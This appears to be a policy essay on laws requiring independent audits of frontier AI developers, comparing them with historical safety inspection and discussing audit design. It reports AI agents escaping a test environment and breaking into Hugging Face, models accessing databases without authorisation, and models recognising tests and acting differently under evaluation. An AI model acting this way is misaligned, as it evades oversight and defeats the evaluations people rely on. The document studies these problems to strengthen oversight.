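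The Massachusetts proposal may not survive, because the House passed its own version of the bill by 148 votes to 2 with no rules on frontier AI (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July, and it lapses unless the chambers pass an agreed version by 5 January 2027. In California, the newly proposed Assure Act would put outside auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

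### Federal bills and the charge of capture

In Congress, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have independent verification organizations (IVOs) audit frontier models twice a year. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, would license the IVOs. Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It grew out of the same effort, according to *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Lori Trahan's office. The bill would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department.

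A federal licence could keep out incompetent or compromised auditors. But the Commerce Department would be licensing the auditors of an industry it also has the job of promoting. The draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would encourage auditors to report bad news without fear of being sued by the developer, but it would also stop people harmed by a careless audit from suing the auditor.

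The draft would also override some state laws on AI. If Congress passed it before 2028, the Illinois audits might never happen, although stricter federal ones could replace them.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader federal law in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic, described by Kalkar and colleagues, would have let the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk".

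David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The worry is that a leading company will help write rules that suit it and burden its rivals. Similarly, some food producers supported the 1906 act because it would handicap their competitors. AI companies also backed the Illinois bill, according to Governing (2026), and it passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. The companies' support probably means the bill is not very demanding.

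The charge is weaker against Amodei's plan, though. The government would be able to block Anthropic's own training, which is an odd request from a company that only wants an advantage. A waiting period would also hold back whichever company had the strongest model. Capture is more likely to come through the details, especially if developers get to pick the outside testers.

### Which incidents lawmakers had in mind

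The first laws were passed before the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, so this obvious candidate for a focusing event cannot explain them. Virginia, Connecticut and Illinois had all passed theirs by the end of May, and California's bills had been under discussion since 2025. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for these laws, also points out in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that state lawmakers had started before the break-in.

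Illinois State Senator Mary Edly-Allen wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Pritzker blamed Congress and the President for failing to act, saying many of them were "captive to special interests" (Daily Herald). Because the argument in Illinois was about a disaster that had not happened, the state is a modest exception to the pattern in American drug law, where a long-stalled bill passed only after people died.

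The break-in may have influenced what came next, but there is little evidence that it did. The Massachusetts Senate voted the same month, but its amendment does not mention the incident. A FRONTIER Act supporter at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued for outside evaluation "after the past few weeks" without naming any event (Capitol Releases). Kalkar and colleagues do attribute calls for better evaluation to a series of break-ins and leaks by AI agents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) cites models' unauthorised access to outside databases as evidence that once-hypothetical risks have become real.

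By December 2026, the break-in had led companies to make promises and had increased interest in bills, but it had not led to an American law requiring audits. That could change quickly, since several bills are already written.

### How long AI's delay has been

The Illinois audit rule takes effect on 1 January 2028, five years and one month after ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. The first audit report may come later, because the act requires a developer to hire an auditor each year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

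These dates, like those for older technologies, can be disputed. OpenAI began offering other businesses access to an earlier model, GPT-3, in June 2020, so ChatGPT was not the first commercial use of this kind of AI. Europe also acted sooner than Illinois.

| End event | Years from GPT-3's commercial release (2020) | Years from ChatGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025: EU duties on general-purpose models begin | 5.1 | 2.7 |
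| August 2026: European Commission can evaluate models | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| January 2028: yearly audits in Illinois | 7.6 | 5.1 |

Every interval in the table is short by historical standards. American steamboat owners first had to pay for inspections 31 years after Fulton's first commercial trip, and companies selling shares to the public had to hire auditors about 40 years after outside audits became established. These are the right comparisons for Illinois because in both cases, as in Illinois, the examined firm paid.

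Comparing AI's five years with the 45 years for steamboats or the 18 for nuclear power would be misleading, because those figures run until the first examiner that passed most of the five tests of independence, and an auditor in Illinois need not pass most of them. The European Commission has a stronger claim to independence, since no AI company can dismiss its staff or cut its budget, and it can demand access to models. But it also promotes investment in European AI, so it fails the promotion test, much as the Air Safety Board of 1938 did. If the Commission counts anyway, Europe's delay was less than four years, although the power to examine a model is useful only if the Commission uses it.

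### The Illinois audits and the five tests

The table scores the audits that Illinois has enacted and the model evaluations in the Massachusetts Senate amendment.

| Test | Illinois audit | Massachusetts evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | No: the developer chooses | No: the developer chooses |
| Pay | No: the developer pays, but not by result | Partly: the developer pays unless the state arranges other money |
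| No promoting parent | Depends on the auditor | Depends on the evaluator, which must disclose other work for the developer |
| Access to evidence | Partly: necessary materials, under the developer's security rules | Mostly: also the most capable models and answers to questions |
| Publication | Partly: the developer must publish, but makes the redactions | Mostly: the evaluator publishes, with limited redactions |

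The Illinois audit clearly fails the first two tests and does not clearly pass any of the others. The auditor is entitled to access everything "reasonably necessary", but the developer can ban copying or note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The act does not name anyone to settle disputes over what is necessary. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitrator for such disputes. They would also let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company could not get a better result by withholding material.

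The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and the report. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but it must explain in general terms what it removed and why. This is better than the veto Anthropic held over one of METR's reviews, because a developer cannot legally suppress the whole report. But even the attorney general is entitled only to a redacted copy under the act. An official who suspected that a company had hidden an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret might have to go to court to find out.

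The dismissals at OpenAI also highlight a gap in the act. It protects safety employees from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, the state's emergency management agency, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it does not list outside auditors. An employee who speaks frankly to an auditor may therefore have less protection than one who goes straight to the government, although the auditor is the person most likely to be asking questions.

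Kalkar and colleagues point out a problem that even good rules about money would not solve. The few qualified evaluators often come from the same professional and social circles as the developers' staff and think about AI risk in similar ways. None of the five tests covers this, nor do the Illinois and California definitions of independence.

Illinois could fix the worst of these faults before the audits begin. It requires audits but has no list of approved auditors like the one California is building, which no one is required to use. A state with both a list and a requirement could assign the auditors and set their fees, as Gujarat now does for polluting plants. It would need more than a handful of competent auditors to choose from, which is a good reason to start paying for their training before 2028.

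## Whether the historical pattern carries over to AI

The case for building independent AI examiners before a disaster usually rests on an argument from history. It runs roughly like this:

1. The causes that delayed independent examiners for boilers, medicines, aircraft and reactors are also present in AI.
2. AI could do harm faster than those technologies did, or harm that is harder to reverse, so waiting would cost more.
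3. Examiners set up now would find enough dangers, and get enough of them fixed, to be worth the money.
4. Governments should therefore set them up before a disaster.

The third step is easy to leave out, but the first two show only that independent safety evaluation of AI will probably come late. They don't show that earlier evaluation would help.

### Missing knowledge, and machines that recognise a test

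Before 1836, American legislators could fairly say that nobody knew what a boiler inspector should look for. AI evaluators also lack reliable tests, and an AI model, unlike a boiler, may behave differently when someone is inspecting it.

Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco call this problem the "measurement trap" in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). Once people know how others will judge them, they try to score well on the measure, and it stops tracking what it was meant to track. Their example is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran during it. An AI company could cheat in the same way, but a model can also learn to recognize a test and behave differently during it without anyone telling it to. Apollo encountered a form of this problem when Claude Opus 4.6 kept remarking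 that it seemed to be in a test.

Contamination is a simpler version of the trap. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data accidentally included material from several standard benchmarks. A high score on such a benchmark may reflect ability or just familiarity with the questions.

Gasser and colleagues go too far when they say that every test inevitably decays. They describe benchmarks as feeding directly into what a model learns to maximise, which can be true of a public benchmark but not of questions that the developer never sees. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies promise not to view, keep or train on an evaluator's test material, and that evaluators plant marker data in it to catch companies that break the promise. This would deal with memorised answers but would not stop a model from recognising the general style of a test.

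The best way to check a safety test is to see what happens after the technology is in use. If a boiler passed inspection and then exploded, everyone knew that something was wrong with the boiler, the crew or the test. This check is weak for AI, because methods for monitoring it after release lag well behind methods for testing it beforehand, according to a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology summarised by Gasser and colleagues. Gasser and colleagues suggest that every major evaluation framework should expire unless someone shows that it still works, and that there should be an institution whose main job is to test the tests. They cite the Hubble telescope, which went into orbit with a misshapen mirror because the instrument used to approve the mirror was badly calibrated and nobody had done an effective independent cross-check.

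So the first premise holds for missing knowledge. That ignorance is a reason to start early, since good experiments take time (the Franklin Institute's took about six years). But it also weakens the third premise, because an examiner with a bad test can certify a dangerous model as safe.

### The other causes of delay

Two more causes carry over with little change. The American government's AI testing body is part of a department that promotes the industry, and developers usually choose their own outside evaluators. AI also lacks the condition that best explains early oversight elsewhere, which is the need for government permission to begin. An American AI company can train a model without anything comparable to the act of Parliament that a British railway company needed before it could lay track.

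The pattern of regulating only after a disaster carries over less well to AI. Illinois passed its audit law before any AI catastrophe, and a poll cited by Kalkar and colleagues found that 86% of Americans favour mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers even if development slows down. Olson's theory of lobbying is a reason for caution about the poll, since people can support a rule without working to get it passed. But the politics of AI safety are clearly further along than those of drug safety were before 1937.

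### Whether AI leaves less time to react

The clearest support for the second premise comes from models with public weights (the numbers that make a model work). Federal inspectors recovered nearly all the unused Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

Speed is more disputed. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies, although they could hardly program at all four years earlier. If AI keeps improving at this pace, a delay as long as the 12 years American airlines went without federal oversight would span several generations of much more capable models.

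Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, and argue that it may transform society, but only over decades. New methods can appear quickly, but people still have to turn them into products and reorganise their work around them. Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

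Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can identify most of AI's risks before people use it. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting the doctor's diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into resilience, or preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Their proposals include early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against cyberattacks.

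Much of the disagreement is about whether harm starts in development or deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's risks come mainly from deployment. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against this view, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and no customer had to adopt anything first. AI companies have also adopted their own products much faster than hospitals have. Slow adoption may well give regulators time to respond to harms that spread through ordinary use, but it gives little protection against an accident inside a developer.

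Their view leaves room for independent examiners. They want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a major goal, and an outsider who examines a company and publishes the results reduces uncertainty. Their objection applies much more strongly to licensing systems that restrict what people may build on the basis of disputed predictions.

They also favour policies that will help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. Audits nearly meet that standard because they are cheap. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a moderately thorough audit might cost $1 million or more. For the smallest company that the Illinois law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, though that leaves out the time its employees would spend on the audit. A government could think that cost worth paying without being sure that AI is unusually dangerous.

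### Fast updates, few developers and willing companies

AI differs from the older technologies in ways that affect what a good examiner would look like, most awkwardly in how often it is updated. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading lab's model releases at about two months, and they argue that a finding about one version should not automatically apply to the next. A yearly audit could miss five or six releases. Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, since companies also change the software and safety settings around a model.

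Annual tests made sense for boilers, which aged slowly. At AI companies, they suit only what changes slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release. Brundage and colleagues propose adding reviews after major releases and incidents, along with automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. US medical device regulation offers a partial model. Gasser and colleagues describe guidance under which a company submits a plan in advance for how an AI device will change and how the company will check each change. Fast updates are a good reason not to copy an old inspection timetable, but they also make a permanent examiner with continuing access more useful.

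Oversight of AI is easier to organise because there are few leading developers. A single public body could examine all of them, which would be impractical with thousands of firms. But having so few developers also makes private auditors more dependent on each client. Accountants often see a threat to a firm's independence once one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees, and an AI auditor with five equal clients would get 20% from each. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI auditors may find the usual limits hard to meet and might need a higher one. It would be better if auditors weren't paid directly by their clients.

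Developers' own calls for audits probably make a law more likely. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety testing and to let the government block or delay dangerous deployments (Quartz, 2026). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, complained that "policy—and especially legislation—moves very slowly" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). But under the framework summarised in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, developers would hire the independent evaluator themselves.

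OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises it for giving far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on measurement methods, thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. Steamboat owners behaved similarly in 1852, when many supported inspection and also got rid of a rule that presumed them negligent after an explosion. Industry support may therefore bring some kind of oversight sooner but delay the creation of an independent overseer.

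### The risk of fixing the wrong rule in place

Acting early means writing rules before people know much about a technology, which is half of Collingridge's dilemma. The food-additive ban of 1958 shows how long a bad rule can last. The same could happen with early AI rules, which identified dangerous models by the computing power developers used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Brundage and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and the computing power a model uses while answering have since become more important. A law that counts only pre-training could miss a very capable model.

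Legislators still like thresholds based on training compute because they are easy to apply. The Illinois threshold is 10^26 training calculations, and Anthropic's proposal to Congress would start at 10^25. Both add financial tests, so coverage at least doesn't depend on one technical measure.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that laws will use overly broad categories. A law that calls all AI in insurance or hiring "high-risk" treats software that reads scanned forms like software that decides whom to hire. They conclude that regulation needs to be flexible, not that governments should avoid it.

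This objection applies mainly to what the examiner tests. Rules about who appoints the examiner, who pays and who controls publication don't become obsolete when a company finds a new way to train a model. A legislature could set those rules in a statute now and let the examiner revise the tests and thresholds, much as the National Institutes of Health revised its guidelines on genetic engineering within three years.

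### Whose questions the examiners answer

Kalkar and colleagues support independent verification organizations (IVOs) but think lawmakers are designing them around the wrong people. Most of the American laws and bills on IVOs focus on frontier developers and catastrophic risks. An employer that uses AI to sort job applications needs different evidence, such as whether the system treats applicants fairly in that particular job. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organizations used AI in at least one business function. They fear that the country will end up with examiners who are good at answering developers' questions but of little use to schools, hospitals and employers.

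Organisations that use AI also struggle to get information from the companies that make it. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on outside developers for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for that data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely answers, which delayed later audits. Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring developers to share information with whoever evaluates a system in use, under suitable security rules.

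A test of a model cannot replace a test of its use, and the sepsis tool is a good example. But an employer or hospital has no way to examine what happens inside a developer before the developer sells anything. So if there are too few evaluators to examine both developers and the uses of their models, they should start with the developers. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time at organisations specialising in safety evaluations of frontier AI.

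Both groups recommend more of the work they already do, so they have a stake in the answer. Two of the four people who wrote the IVO paper organise a project that tests AI in real-world use, and many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that evaluate frontier models. Either group may still be right, but their stake is a reason not to leave the choice of priorities to evaluators.

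### When public bodies do the auditing themselves

A government that wants early examiners still has to decide whether to employ them or supervise private ones. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing systems, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. They found that public bodies did more of the auditing themselves when a few companies dominated the industry and when the audits were more "critical", meaning that the risks were uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, compliance was costly to check and the evidence was sensitive.

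They also scored each industry from 1 to 3 on these and a few other factors, such as how much attention the public paid to its risks. The table gives some of the averages.

| Audited activity | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | 2.66 |
| Aircraft safety | 2.43 |
| Medical software | 2.29 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 |
| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.86 |

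The comparison places AI anywhere from just above company accounts to beyond nuclear cybersecurity, so it cannot settle how a government should audit AI. That depends on how dangerous AI is, which people disagree about.

The study also describes who does the auditing but not how well it works. Stein and colleagues assume that an auditing system will tend to work if its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. Aviation suggests that an agency can officially be closely involved and still depend on the company for most of what it knows. Stein and colleagues class aviation as an industry in which public bodies are heavily involved at every stage, yet Boeing had self-certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts, according to Brundage and colleagues.

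Their advice for AI is still sensible. Public bodies would take a direct part in tests for the gravest risks, especially tests that need sensitive information or access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision would review company governance and run most security checks and standard benchmarks. Under that division, private auditors could reasonably do the Illinois audit, which checks whether a company followed its own plan, but Illinois has provided no one to supervise them.

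Stein and colleagues think the public body would need hundreds of auditing staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States. They scaled the staff of existing regulators to the size of the AI industry, which they put at $25 billion. Scaling from medical software regulators gave 100 to 200 people, and scaling from nuclear cybersecurity regulators gave 1,250 to 2,000. They admit the method is crude, since an industry's revenue may be a poor guide to how many audits it needs. Britain's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, so a staff of hundreds seems realistic.

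### The four assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* contains the most detailed plan for private examiners. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify, not how safe the company is. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's precautions are terrible. The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

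| Level | Time and cost | What auditors use | What they could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests of several model versions, and the company's own statements | Hidden abilities and any deliberate concealment | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Internal documents, staff interviews, and repeats of some company tests | Secret training runs and skilled fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
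| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

AAL-1 is the recommended minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic was close to AAL-2 in length and access, but it covered only one subject. The dates for the two highest levels were set on the assumption of heavy investment soon in new verification methods.

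The scale would make it harder for a company to present a three-week test as a full inspection. But it covers only companies that keep their model weights private, which is a large gap because publishing weights is the clearest example of a release that nobody can undo.

### Which parts of the design have evidence behind them

The best-supported part of the plan is checking the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues want a body, like the accounting board Congress created after Enron, that could set standards for AI auditors and take away their accreditation. In Gujarat, rechecking was one of several changes that together made audits more accurate, and it seemed to help even at plants that still chose and paid their auditors. The accounting board is a less encouraging precedent, because its inspectors keep finding careless, box-ticking audits.

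The plan's rules on payment are weaker than the evidence supports. Brundage and colleagues require funding from a source other than the developer only at AAL-3 and above, so developers could still pay for every kind of audit the plan recommends today. They call for urgent research into alternatives but don't endorse one, saying there is little evidence about which works. Some evidence does exist, the best of which is the Gujarat experiment. Kalkar and colleagues go further and propose a compulsory fund, with an administrator who chooses and pays the evaluators. Evaluators would compete for the work, whereas Gujarat assigned auditors at random, but both systems stop the examined firm from rewarding leniency.

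The case for examining a whole AI company, and not just its models, rests on accident investigations. Before the 737 MAX crashes, 39% of the Boeing employees surveyed had felt undue pressure from managers and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety problems, according to Brundage and colleagues. Testing the aircraft would not have revealed this. These findings are good evidence about how organisations fail, but nobody has measured how many accidents an audit of a company's culture prevents.

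The case for continuous monitoring rests mostly on how quickly AI changes. That reasoning is good, but watching a company more often may achieve little if nobody acts on moderate violations. In Gujarat, extra government inspections brought no clear fall in pollution.

Brundage and colleagues base AAL-4 almost entirely on an analogy with the verification of arms control treaties, in which each side assumes the other may cheat. AAL-4 could eventually matter for an agreement between the United States and China, but no AI evaluator has worked under anything like it.

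Brundage and colleagues' most debatable choice is their preference for private auditors. They argue that governments cannot match the industry's salaries and may lack the necessary expertise or speed. The Federal Aviation Administration's dependence on Boeing supports their argument. But private auditors approved Enron's accounts, and private boiler inspectors in Britain lobbied against public inspection. Using both public and private examiners, in a system like the one Stein and colleagues suggest, would reduce the damage if either kind failed.

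Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that auditing needs safety standards that companies have strong reasons to follow. An AI auditor who reaches AAL-3 but reports to nobody with the power to act would be like Britain's early railway inspectors, who warned about the junction near Warrington but could not make the company act.
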